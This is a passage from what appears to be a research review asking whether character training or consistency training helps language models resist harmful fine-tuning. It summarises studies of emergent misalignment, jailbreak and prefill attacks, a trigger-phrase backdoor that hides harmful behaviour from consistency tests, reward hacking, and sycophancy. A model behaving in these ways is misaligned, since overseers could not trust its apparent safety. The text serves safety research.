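| A | 1 | 1.9 | −0.6 | Complies |
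| A | 2 | 2.0 | −0.5 | Complies |
| A | 3 | 2.1 | −0.4 | Complies |
| B | 1 | −1.0 | −3.5 | Complies |
| B | 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| B | 3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Refuses |

Before the attack, A refuses in all three contexts and B refuses in two, so A is the more consistent model. After the attack, A no longer refuses in any of them, while B still refuses in two. A's margins are nearly equal, so they all fall below zero at almost the same point, as expected under the single-point-of-failure objection.

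The threshold determines which model counts as more resistant. If an attack counts as successful when the model complies in at least two contexts, A fails once its margins fall by 2.0 and B once its margins fall by 4.0. If compliance in one context is enough, A withstands a fall of up to 1.9, while B has already failed before the attack starts.

### When consistency tracks resistance

Consistency does track resistance among models whose margins have a similar spread but different averages. Suppose a model's margins across contexts follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. Its refusal rate is

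r = Φ(m/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chance that two randomly chosen contexts lead to the same decision is r² + (1 − r)². If each training step lowers every margin by c, the model refuses in only half of the contexts after m/c steps.

The table shows four invented models with c = 0.1.

| Average margin, m | Spread, s | Refusal rate before | Agreement before | Steps until half comply |
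|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 73.3% | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 97.7% | 95.6% | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 30 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 10 |

Among the three models with a spread of 1, those with higher agreement take more fine-tuning steps to break. The model with a spread of 1/3 doesn't fit this pattern, because it is as consistent as the model with an average margin of 3 but breaks after a third as many steps. Agreement depends on m/s, while the number of steps depends on m/c, so a smaller spread can make a model more consistent without making it harder to break.

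The rate c can also differ between models, and the results of Ji and colleagues suggest that extra safety training can raise it. If such training tripled both m and c, the model would become more consistent at the same spread, but the attack would take the same number of steps.

Even where consistency tracks resistance in this illustration, it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses the refusal rate r, because agreement is calculated from r alone. In real models, agreement could add some information, since two models with the same refusal rate can differ in whether they comply with a few requests every time or with many requests occasionally. A tester who can read token probabilities could estimate the margins directly and so distinguish the two models that both refuse 99.9 percent of the time, which is impossible from their decisions alone.

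## Does training a stable character or consistent answers make a model harder to break?

Training a chosen character into a model can make it less prone to emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. But in the experiment closest to this question, the benefit was modest for one model and, for another, depended heavily on which character was trained. Consistency training has reduced several failures caused by prompts, but most experiments either involve no harmful fine-tuning or apply consistency training afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whether it helps a model resist harmful fine-tuning.

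### Eleven characters under harmful fine-tuning

The closest experiment appears in a 2026 forum post, *Context Awareness*. It started from 11 versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, each of which Maiya and colleagues had trained to express a different character. The characters included goodness, humor, sarcasm, sycophancy and a subtly malicious one called "misalignment". Maiya and colleagues begin with a constitution, which lists first-person traits and pairs each one with questions about varied situations. For example, a trait about being honest even when the truth hurts comes with questions about grief, job rejection and failed relationships. The model learns to prefer answers that fit the traits, then trains on reflections it has written about itself.

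The researchers fine-tuned each version and the original model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They asked every resulting model the same 8 general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 50 times each, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers classed answers scoring 30 or less as critically misaligned. They also fine-tuned the models on insecure code, but left those results out of the totals because every model still scored above 94.

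All 11 character-trained models gave fewer critically misaligned answers than the original model. The table shows four of them, along with two models trained on constitutions that the researchers wrote. "Metacommunication" trains a model to distinguish between kinds of messages, e.g. to treat a training example as evidence about a task rather than as a reason to change its values. "Goodness-Meta-V2" combines such traits with the goodness character.

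| Character | Critically misaligned answers | Answers scored | z, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | 1,200 | – |
| Misalignment | 6.0% | 1,200 | 1.0 |
| Sarcasm | 5.3% | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4.8% | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| Humor | 4.4% | 1,200 | 2.7 |
| Goodness-Meta-V2 | 3.8% | about 240 | 1.9 |
| Metacommunication | 7.9% | about 240 | −0.5 |

The last column follows from the published rates. It divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

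z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the rate in both groups combined. If two models were equally susceptible and all answers were independent, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in 20. By this test the humor character probably helped, but the misalignment character may have made no difference. Goodness-Meta-V2 has the lowest rate, but with so few answers it is indistinguishable from humor (z is about 0.5).

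### Are the differences real?

The answers come from only 8 questions, so they are not independent. If m answers share a question and have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 answers per question and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and z for humor falls from 2.7 to about 1.5. Asking every model the same questions cancels some of this extra variance, but not the part that arises if character training helps on some questions and not on others. Humor was also the best of 11 characters, and the largest of 11 differences is probably partly due to luck.

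All 11 characters did better than the original model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every comparison uses the same baseline. If all 12 models were equally susceptible, the original would still do worst one time in 12 by chance. The researchers also trained only one model for each pair of character and dataset, so an unlucky run for the original would make every character look better.

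The difference in average alignment scores is harder to explain by chance. The 11 characters averaged between 84.6 and 85.8, while the original model averaged 80.0. If scores varied by several points from one training run to the next, the characters' averages should have been further apart. Training a character therefore probably gives Qwen some protection, though how much is uncertain.

The protection also varied with the kind of advice. After training on medical advice, the original model gave critically misaligned answers 13.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for the humor character. After training on financial advice, the mathematical character did slightly worse than the original, at 5.2 versus 4.5 percent. That gap is only about three answers out of 400, so it doesn't indicate a particular weakness.

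### Does any stable character protect a model?

On Llama 3.1 8B, the kind of character the model has matters a great deal. This contradicts the conclusion the researchers draw from their Qwen results, that developers need not train a model to be good: "You just need to give it any stable character." The sarcastic character on Llama gave critically misaligned answers 17.2 percent of the time, and its average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for the original Llama. The goodness and loving characters did far better than anything on Qwen, with no answer out of 1,200 scoring 50 or below.

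The misalignment character only weakly supports the claim, even on Qwen. Its constitution encourages hidden harm and discourages open hostility, so a judge that scores how aligned an answer looks may miss some of the damage. The character was clearly harmful in at least one respect before the attack, since Maiya and colleagues found that this training cut Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 54.7 to 35.6 percent.

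Another problem is that the models trained to have a character had all gone through two more rounds of training than the original model before the attack. A similar amount of training on ordinary conversations might have had the same effect. Testing a control model with that training but no particular character would show whether the character itself made a difference.

The researchers favor a third explanation, that writing and reflecting on varied situations teaches a model to recognize what kind of message it is reading. The model would then treat harmful examples as evidence about the immediate context rather than about its own identity. But the model trained on the metacommunication constitution, which targets this skill, had a rate of critical misalignment no better than the original model's. Its average score was somewhat higher (83.6 versus 80.0), so the skill may help a little, but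 it probably doesn't explain most of the protection.

The experiment also does not show whether consistency predicts resistance. The researchers scored alignment and coherence after the attack, but not how consistently each character behaved before it. They describe the characters as stable because of how Maiya and colleagues trained them. The Llama result would fit the claim that consistency protects a model if sarcasm had made Llama's behavior erratic, but would count against it if the sarcastic Llama had been consistent. Testing each character on reworded versions of the same prompts before the attack would have been enough to tell.

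Another limitation is that the outcome was emergent misalignment, and none of the 8 questions tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A Qwen model with a humorous character might keep giving kind answers to questions about ruling the world, yet stop refusing harmful requests as quickly as any other model.

### Movement inside the model

The researchers also looked at the model's internal activations during the harmful fine-tuning. They averaged the original Qwen's activations over its answers before the fine-tuning, did the same for its answers afterward, and called the direction from the first average to the second the misalignment direction. They then measured how far the original model and the goodness character moved along it. In every layer, the original moved quickly and then leveled off, while the goodness character moved more slowly and stopped well short of the original.

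This fits the idea that character training makes the model resist change, but the measurement is biased toward that result. The direction comes from the original model's own movement, so all of that movement lies along it. A second model that moved equally far at 60 degrees to the first would appear to have moved only half as far. The goodness character may therefore have changed less, or changed in a different direction. Comparing the total distance each model moved, or taking the direction from a third model, would help settle this. The comparison also covers only one character.

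In another experiment, the researchers changed the harmful data instead of the model. After each piece of bad advice, they added a short reflection by the undamaged model on whether the advice was appropriate. With financial advice, the original model's alignment score settled at around 50 without the reflections and at 75 to 80 with them. The goodness character scored 85 to 90 without them. These figures are best compared only with one another, because a score of 50 on one dataset is hard to reconcile with the original model's average of 80 across all three. The reflections could help only a developer who controls the fine-tuning data, since an attacker would have no reason to add them.

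### When the trained character is the problem

Character training can also cause the failures it is meant to prevent. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars, written in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic or "hallucinating" (confidently making things up). Training on the evil character produced much more misalignment than training on merely incorrect advice, which produced almost none under their strict definition of misalignment. The evil character also left the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, nearly unchanged, while incorrect advice lowered them.

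Su and colleagues argue that models learn a general disposition, not just a set of wrong answers. The comparison cannot fully establish this because the evil answers, unlike the incorrect ones, are openly malicious, so some of the difference may reflect more harmful data. But the dispositions did carry over to topics outside the training data.

These characters also made the models easier to jailbreak. Before the fine-tuning, prompts written to suit one of the characters elicited usable harmful help at most 1 percent of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 76 percent of the time on the evil version of Llama and 81 percent on the evil version of Qwen. On the sycophantic versions, which had learned only to flatter and agree, they succeeded 56 percent of the time for Llama and 45 percent for Qwen.

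In another experiment, the researchers trained models to express the character only when a trigger phrase appeared. These models refused 92 to 97 percent of harmful requests without the trigger, but with the trigger and a suitable prompt, they gave usable harmful help 44 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the character and model. Such a model would appear both stable and safe in a consistency test that didn't include the trigger.

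### Values that start in pretraining

If a character added after pretraining is only a thin layer, building it in earlier might make it last longer. Minder and colleagues tested this with the first-person reflections described earlier, which another model wrote from a constitution for about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third in both. The other two were trained without reflections, and for one of these the researchers also excluded harmful documents. All five then received the same post-training.

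Late reflections improved resistance to jailbreaks but not choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the model with early reflections chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the one with late reflections, and about 18 points less often than the standard model. Models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, early reflections had an advantage of only about 4 points over late ones on the dilemmas, so the effect may grow with scale.

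The early values appeared in the finished assistant only if post-training connected them to it, a process Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Their post-training answers expressed the same constitution as the reflections. When they used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while the standard model never did, so the assistant had evidently kept something it learned only in pretraining.

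They then tried to break this connection by changing the marker that introduces the assistant's answers, or by removing the internal direction associated with refusal. Either change destroyed jailbreak resistance in every version, and the versions with reflections lost the most. But models with early reflections still did better than the others on the moral dilemmas. The researchers suggest that stronger alignment may give a model a sharper internal representation of harm that is easier to find and remove. If they are right, training that improves a model's ordinary behavior could make some kinds of tampering more effective.

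The closest test to a fine-tuning attack was further training on 60,000 harmless chemistry examples. Afterward, the models answered between 20 and 60 percent of direct harmful requests, up from about 2 percent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. All the models also did worse on the tests of values, though those with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought compliance back to about 2 percent in every version.

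These results suggest that a model's values and character can partly survive further training even when its refusals do not. The evidence about values is limited because the researchers measured them from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice options, not from free answers. The training on harmless chemistry was also not designed to change the models' values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, where the later training was harmful, models with a better start were not meaningfully more resistant.

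### How consistency training works

Character training aims at consistency indirectly, by giving the model a character to be consistent with. Consistency training rewards it directly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

L = average over x, τ₁ and τ₂ of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)).

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, such as alone and after a persona description. The function f picks out what should stay the same, and d measures how much it differs between the two presentations. Methods fall into two families, depending on their choice of f.

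Output-level methods train the model to give matching answers to a plain prompt and an altered version of it. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the altered one. Activation-level methods train the model's internal states to match while it reads the parts that the two prompts share. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads and adds to. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduces two more activation-level methods. One compares attention patterns, and the other compares the activity of the small neural network in each layer.

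The objective alone does not say which behavior is right, since a model that gives every prompt the same useless answer satisfies it perfectly. Most methods therefore hold the response to the plain prompt fixed and adjust only the response to the altered one. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, do this for personas. For a harmful request q and a persona p, they penalize the divergence

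KL[π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q)],

where π gives the probabilities of the model's answers and the first term stays fixed.

Suppose a model refuses a request 99 percent of the time without a persona and 40 percent with one. If it can only refuse or comply, the divergence is about 0.86. Training that raises the refusal rate with the persona to 90 percent lowers the divergence to 0.07. But if the model refuses only 1 percent of the time without the persona and 40 percent with it, the divergence is 0.46, and training reduces it by making the model refuse less often with the persona. Li and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with training that favors safe answers over harmful ones. They report that the combination made persona-based jailbreaks much less successful on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while preserving general ability. Because the combination includes direct safety training, the result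 does not show how much consistency contributed.

### Prefills and persona prompts

The two families of methods differ most on prefills, which supply the opening of a harmful answer. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, prefills raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B complied with harmful requests by 52 percentage points. After output-level training, they no longer raised it. The activation-level methods had little or no effect on their own. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal states for the prompt are the same with or without a prefill after it, and these methods have nothing to correct. The output-level training also included some examples of ordinary refusals, so consistency may not explain all of the improvement.

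Results varied more with persona prompts. The researchers showed a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model 32 harmless facts about a person or fictional character, such as a birthplace or a favorite food, and checked whether the model took on that identity. They tested 24 harmful figures and 20 benign ones, but the consistency training used facts about only one, Hitler. Alignment scores run from 0 to 100.

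| Consistency training | Adopted a harmful identity | Alignment, harmful figures | Alignment, benign figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| Outputs (BCT) | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Neural-network activity | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 39% | 69 | 96 |

Output-level training did best, and it worked equally well when the researchers trained on facts about Gandhi instead. The model had apparently learned not to adopt anyone's identity from such facts, not just Hitler's. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test had only four questions, all from the same pool as the training questions. Only the 43 other figures were new to the model.

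This success also does not show that the Assistant character became firmer, because the model stopped taking on the identities of benign figures too. Its range of behavior had narrowed, and stability that comes from such narrowing is weak evidence of resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

### Consistency in the wrong behavior

Training against one kind of inconsistency can help with another. On Gemma 3 27B, output-level training on jailbreaks reduced the effect of prefills from 52 to 34 percentage points. It also reduced sycophancy, although the training data contained no examples of it. But it did not reduce the success rate of the jailbreaks themselves, which was 49 percent before training and 51 percent after.

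Other combinations did harm. Gemma models give increasingly distressed answers when a user repeatedly rejects their work. Output-level training almost eliminated this, but it also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49 to 87 percent. The researchers think the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, even when a user insisted on a dangerous request. In a summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend activation-level methods for failures caused by text around a request, and output-level methods for failures that develop during an answer.

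A model that learns consistency from one kind of example may therefore become less safe on another. A study testing whether consistency training increases resistance to harmful fine-tuning would have to check that the training had made refusals more consistent, not just other behaviors.

### Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning

Some experiments apply consistency training after harmful fine-tuning, so they test whether it can repair a model, not whether it makes the model harder to break. One involves inoculation prompting, a way of limiting emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning on harmful data, the developer adds a system prompt that calls for the harmful behavior, so that the model associates the behavior with the prompt. The model then behaves well without the prompt, but can become misaligned again when the prompt or something similar reappears.

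*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* trained models in this state to answer with the prompt as they had answered without it. When the prompt was present, misalignment fell to nearly zero on average across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Paraphrases of the prompt and indirect references to it also became less effective.

This worked because the models already behaved well on plain prompts. Perfect output-level training makes a model respond to prompts with the altering text as it does to plain prompts, so the rates of misaligned answers become equal. That helps only if the rate on plain prompts was lower, and it cannot reduce that rate. Attackers usually want a model that is harmful on plain prompts, and after such an attack, the training would copy the harmful behavior to prompts with the altering text.

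Africa and Mani show that the effect depends on the model's existing behavior. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in more than 600 runs. One fault was reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Another was reliance on spurious correlations, such as rating a restaurant by whether a review mentions its ambiance. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common. For the two methods that train on pairs of plain and altered prompts, it also gives the average change in the fault's rate, in percentage points.

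| Fault | Runs that improved | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. They compared the answers that two sizes of Llama gave to the same prompts and found that reward hacking varied about ten times as much as sycophancy. Sycophantic answers were already consistent because they followed a fixed template of agreement and praise. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but made almost no difference in the versions with ordinary post-training. Starting from a post-trained model therefore seems to protect against this side effect.

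Only part of the repair came from consistency. The researchers also trained models on a single plain answer of their own to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8 points, so retraining a model on its own output can evidently weaken some faults. The reduction in emergent misalignment was far smaller than with ACT or BCT.

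After the consistency training, the faulty models' average score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 0.003 to 0.113 out of 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The increase is small next to the scores that strong attacks produce in *TamperBench*, and it may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than from the consistency objective. Even so, a developer cannot assume that consistency training leaves refusals intact.

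### Consistency first, attack second

To test whether consistency helps a model resist harmful fine-tuning, researchers have to make the model more consistent before fine-tuning it on harmful data. Africa and Mani did these steps in the opposite order, and Li and colleagues tested prompt-based attacks rather than fine-tuning.

In the closest available test, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat recovery training before fine-tuning it on harmful examples. The recovery training taught the model to refuse after a harmful opening had been inserted into its response, much as it would without one, which amounts to consistency training on prefills. This nearly eliminated the model's vulnerability to prefills but only partly improved its resistance to harmful fine-tuning, after which it still answered more than half of harmful requests. Some of that improvement may have come from the ordinary refusals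 that made up half of the recovery training, rather than from consistency.

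## What happens to consistency when harmful fine-tuning succeeds?

Models generally become less consistent after harmful fine-tuning, but harmless fine-tuning has much of the same effect. In the most detailed study, Costa and Vicente found that the repeatability of models' answers fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code. These figures measure changes after fine-tuning, so they do not show whether models that were more consistent beforehand suffered less damage.

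### Insecure and secure code

Costa and Vicente tested three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5: the original model, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on matching secure code. Each version answered the moral values questionnaire described earlier as 100 different personas, rating each of the 30 items ten times per persona. R measures how closely a persona repeats its own ratings, and S measures how much the personas differ from one another. S rose by 70 percent on average after training on insecure code. The table shows both scores for three of the models.

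| Model | R, original | R, secure code | R, insecure code | S, original | S, secure code | S, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.44 |

Fine-tuning on secure code lowered R by an average of 60 percent, about four-fifths of the 75 percent fall after insecure code. This ratio overstates how much of the loss of consistency is not specific to harmful data, because R is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings. GPT-4o's average standard deviation rose from 0.10 points to 0.18 after secure code and to 0.33 after insecure code, so the increase from secure code was only about a third as large. It was 46 percent as large for Qwen3-235B and 59 percent as large for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning of any kind therefore makes answers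 less repeatable, and harmful data increases the effect.

The effect of secure code may come from training on unfamiliar text. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small Llama model on its own answers to everyday questions weakened its safety far less than fine-tuning it on other answers to the same questions. They measured safety rather than R, so this is only a possible explanation.

The rise in S is more specific to harmful training. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered S in both GPT models and left it almost unchanged in Qwen3-235B, while fine-tuning on insecure code raised it in all three.

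### What the scores can miss

After training on insecure code, the models gave more ratings at the ends of the scale. This polarization can lower R even if a model changes its answer no more often than before. Suppose a persona gives one rating nine times out of ten and another the tenth time. The standard deviation is 0.3 if the two ratings are 3 and 4, but 1.5 if they are 0 and 5. Refusals cannot become polarized in this way because a model either refuses or complies, so a fall in R does not show that a model's refusals have become less repeatable.

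The loss of repeatability also varied by topic. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code, its R on questions about loyalty, authority and purity dropped from between 12 and 14 to between 3 and 3.5. Its R on questions about fairness changed little, and on questions about harm and care it went from 14.8 to 17.9, a difference within the margin of error. Yet GPT-4.1's alignment score fell the most of the four models, so a model can evidently become badly misaligned and still answer questions about harm as repeatably as before.

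S can fail when a model breaks down, as it did with a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The model's coherence score fell from 96 to 28 after training on secure code and to 7 after training on insecure code. The researchers could score only 18 of the insecure version's 240 answers for alignment. They excluded the model from their main analysis because harmless training had damaged it almost as much as harmful training. After training on insecure code, the share of its ratings at the maximum of 5 rose from 32 to 75 percent. This limited how much the personas could differ, so S rose only from 0.79 to 0.88.

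### Damaged characters or damaged ability?

Fine-tuning might make answers erratic by making a model less capable. To check this, Costa and Vicente ran the models repeatedly on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and on a simple lookup task, which tests instruction following. The results are evidence against a uniform loss of ability. The changes in persona ratings also appeared after training on other harmful datasets and on a second questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory of personality traits, so they are not specific to insecure code or moral questions. However, both questionnaires ask a persona to rate statements, and neither tests whether it refuses harmful requests.

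Costa and Vicente attribute the changes to persona-model collapse, their term for a model's loss of distinct characters. To look for this directly, they recorded Qwen3-235B's activations under different persona prompts and estimated how many dimensions the differences between personas occupied. One such estimate is the participation ratio,

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²,

where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions in which the activations differ. If ten directions have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90 percent of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, it is about 1.2.

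The personas occupied fewer effective dimensions in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model or the one trained on secure code. The difference was clearest in the final layers. This comparison covers a single model family, and its uncertainty intervals reflect the choice of personas but not any variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

Other evidence suggests that much of the structure survives. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped how models represent personality traits, including the Big Five, and found the arrangement "highly stable" between aligned models and their corrupted versions. Both findings can be true, because traits could keep their relative positions while persona prompts move the model along fewer of them.

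Costa and Vicente tested whether harmful fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character. If it did, the fine-tuned model should answer the moral questionnaire as that character would. For comparison, they had the original versions of three models play eight toxic personas, such as a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. In these roles, GPT-4.1 gave average ratings of 0.8 on care and 1.0 on fairness. After training on insecure code, and with no persona assigned, it gave 4.2 and 5.0. Its authority ratings rose from 1.6 to 4.7, so it had started to rate nearly everything highly.

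This counts against a switch to any of those eight characters, but another character could have taken over, and Costa and Vicente accept that a shift between characters may accompany the collapse. Qwen3.5 also continued to rate purity lower than other values, so not every model rates everything highly. If collapse is a large part of the damage, though, an attack could succeed by blurring the Assistant rather than replacing it, and the argument that a firmly selected Assistant is harder to displace covers only part of what harmful fine-tuning does.

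### Symptom and predictor

A fall in R after harmful fine-tuning is a sign of damage, but it does not show that R predicts robustness. For R to be a predictor, models with a higher R before the attack would have to be damaged less by it.

The four models give no sign that consistency protects a model from harmful fine-tuning. GPT-4o started with an R of 9.8 and lost 25.5 points on its alignment score, GPT-4.1 started at 14.5 and lost 51.4, and Qwen3-235B started at 20.8 and lost 32.1. Qwen3.5 lost 35.3 points. Wherever its starting R ranks among the others, the rank correlation between starting R and points lost is between 0 and 0.4. If consistency were protective, we would expect a negative correlation.

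But four models are too few to count as evidence against the claim. Even a perfect match with the predicted order would occur by chance one time in 24.

Costa and Vicente also used a different fine-tuning method for each developer's models. They trained both GPT models through OpenAI's service, which updates every weight, and both Qwen models with LoRA. They could not match the learning rates, because OpenAI sets its rate as a multiple of a default that it does not publish. A difference between the GPT and Qwen models could therefore reflect how strong the attack was. Of the two GPT models, which were trained by the same method, the more repeatable one lost about twice as much alignment, but this is only one comparison.

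Adding more models from the same developers would not help much. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured R in 15 models that they had not fine-tuned:

| Family | Models tested | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 |
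| Grok | 2 | 3.3 |

Family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of R. These 15 models would therefore provide little more information than six about whether R predicts damage. Anything else that differs between families could explain a correlation between R and damage equally well. Post-training is a likely explanation, since Costa and colleagues infer that it largely determines R.

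S has the opposite problem. It ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 across the 15 models, which leaves little variation to predict from. S and R were also almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so researchers would have to specify in advance which one they expected to predict resistance.

The drop in alignment score measures the harm done by a fixed amount of training, not how much training an attack needs to succeed. Recording R and the alignment score at several points during fine-tuning would show which falls first. If R fell first, a developer who controls the fine-tuning could use it as an early warning, but still could not use that drop to predict the damage before training began.

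### When a model's self-description is wrong

Questionnaires measure a model's self-reported values, which harmful fine-tuning can make inconsistent with its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and a judge scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked it 150 times which one it resembled more.

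Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports chose the misaligned description 96 to 100 percent of the time. On 87 to 93 percent of the questions, they gave at least one harmful answer in ten runs. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent-persona models because their self-descriptions match their behavior.

Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions, respectively. The researchers call these inverted-persona models.

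The same split appeared when the models had to choose between their own answers and invented alternatives. The model trained on financial advice picked 99 percent of its very harmful answers but did no better than chance on its harmless ones. The insecure-code model picked 97 percent of its harmless answers but only 14 percent of its very harmful ones. A similar split appeared in early tests on Llama 3.1 70B, but most of the evidence comes from one Qwen model.

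This result may help explain why the models that Costa and Vicente trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly. An inverted-persona model could endorse good values on a questionnaire and act against them elsewhere. A consistency score based on questionnaires might then miss the damage entirely, so a tester needs to measure the model's answers to actual requests.

Weckauff and colleagues also tried changing how a model describes itself before fine-tuning it on harmful advice. They first trained it on 600 examples in which the Assistant claims to be conscious. Compared with models trained only on the harmful advice, these models described themselves as more misaligned but gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate. The researchers weren't trying to build a defense, and other kinds of training might work better.

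### Less repeatable safety tests

Damaged models do not behave harmfully every time, so the measured damage depends on how many times a tester asks each question. Weckauff and colleagues found that every model in their study looked more harmful when they counted the worst of ten answers to each question rather than a single answer. If a model has a 10 percent chance of answering any question harmfully, and its answers are independent, a single run will show harm on about 10 percent of questions. Taking the worst of ten runs will show harm on about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

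Scoring each question by its worst answer can also create a false link between consistency and resistance. Suppose another model always answers the same 10 percent of questions harmfully and no others. Its average rate of harmful answers is the same, but ten runs still show harm on only 10 percent of questions, so the more consistent model looks far less damaged by the worst-of-ten measure. A study relating consistency to resistance should therefore define its harm threshold by the average rate of harmful answers, or report both measures.

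Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores also become less stable after fine-tuning. They gave each model the same 440 unsafe requests five times at a temperature of 0.7. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama model criticized a request for an attack on Asian students in one run and wrote a xenophobic attack in another.

Some of this instability is expected when a model no longer refuses nearly every request. With 440 requests per test, chance can produce a standard deviation between tests of at most 0.7 percentage points if the model answers 2 percent of them, but up to 2.4 points if it answers half. A fine-tuned model's scores could therefore be less stable just because their average is no longer near zero.

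Variation between training runs is harder to deal with, because repeating the test does not reduce it. The widest range of harmfulness scores that Fraser and colleagues found across five random seeds was 0.73 to 0.82. If the scores follow a bell curve, this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The measured difference between two models, each fine-tuned once, would then have a standard error of about 0.055. Fine-tuning each model five times would reduce the standard error to about 0.025, which is still too large to detect a difference of 0.03 reliably.

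Safeguards in a company's fine-tuning service may also make results harder to interpret. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell, whereas the open models' scores rose. The service's log listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. Costa and Vicente also used OpenAI's service for both GPT models, so the damage they measured may partly reflect the company's safeguards rather than the models' own resistance.

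## Which measurements taken before fine-tuning predict the damage?

Researchers do not appear to have shown that any measurement taken before fine-tuning predicts which models in a large set will be damaged most. Most published predictors, which a consistency score would have to outperform, instead forecast which questions a fine-tuned model will answer harmfully or which training data will do harm.

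| Measurement | Access needed | What it forecasts | Models tested | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after random changes to the weights | Weights | Attack success rate (ASR) after harmful fine-tuning | 2 | Models |
| Effect of the first training step | Weights and training data | Shift toward misaligned answers | 1 | Test questions |
| Distance from the training data | Internal activations and training prompts | Harmfulness of answers | 6 | Test questions |
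| Activations on the test questions | Internal activations, and scores from a model already fine-tuned | Alignment scores | 2 | Test questions |
| Risk score for each training example | Weights, training data and two earlier training runs | Loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning | 3 | Training examples |
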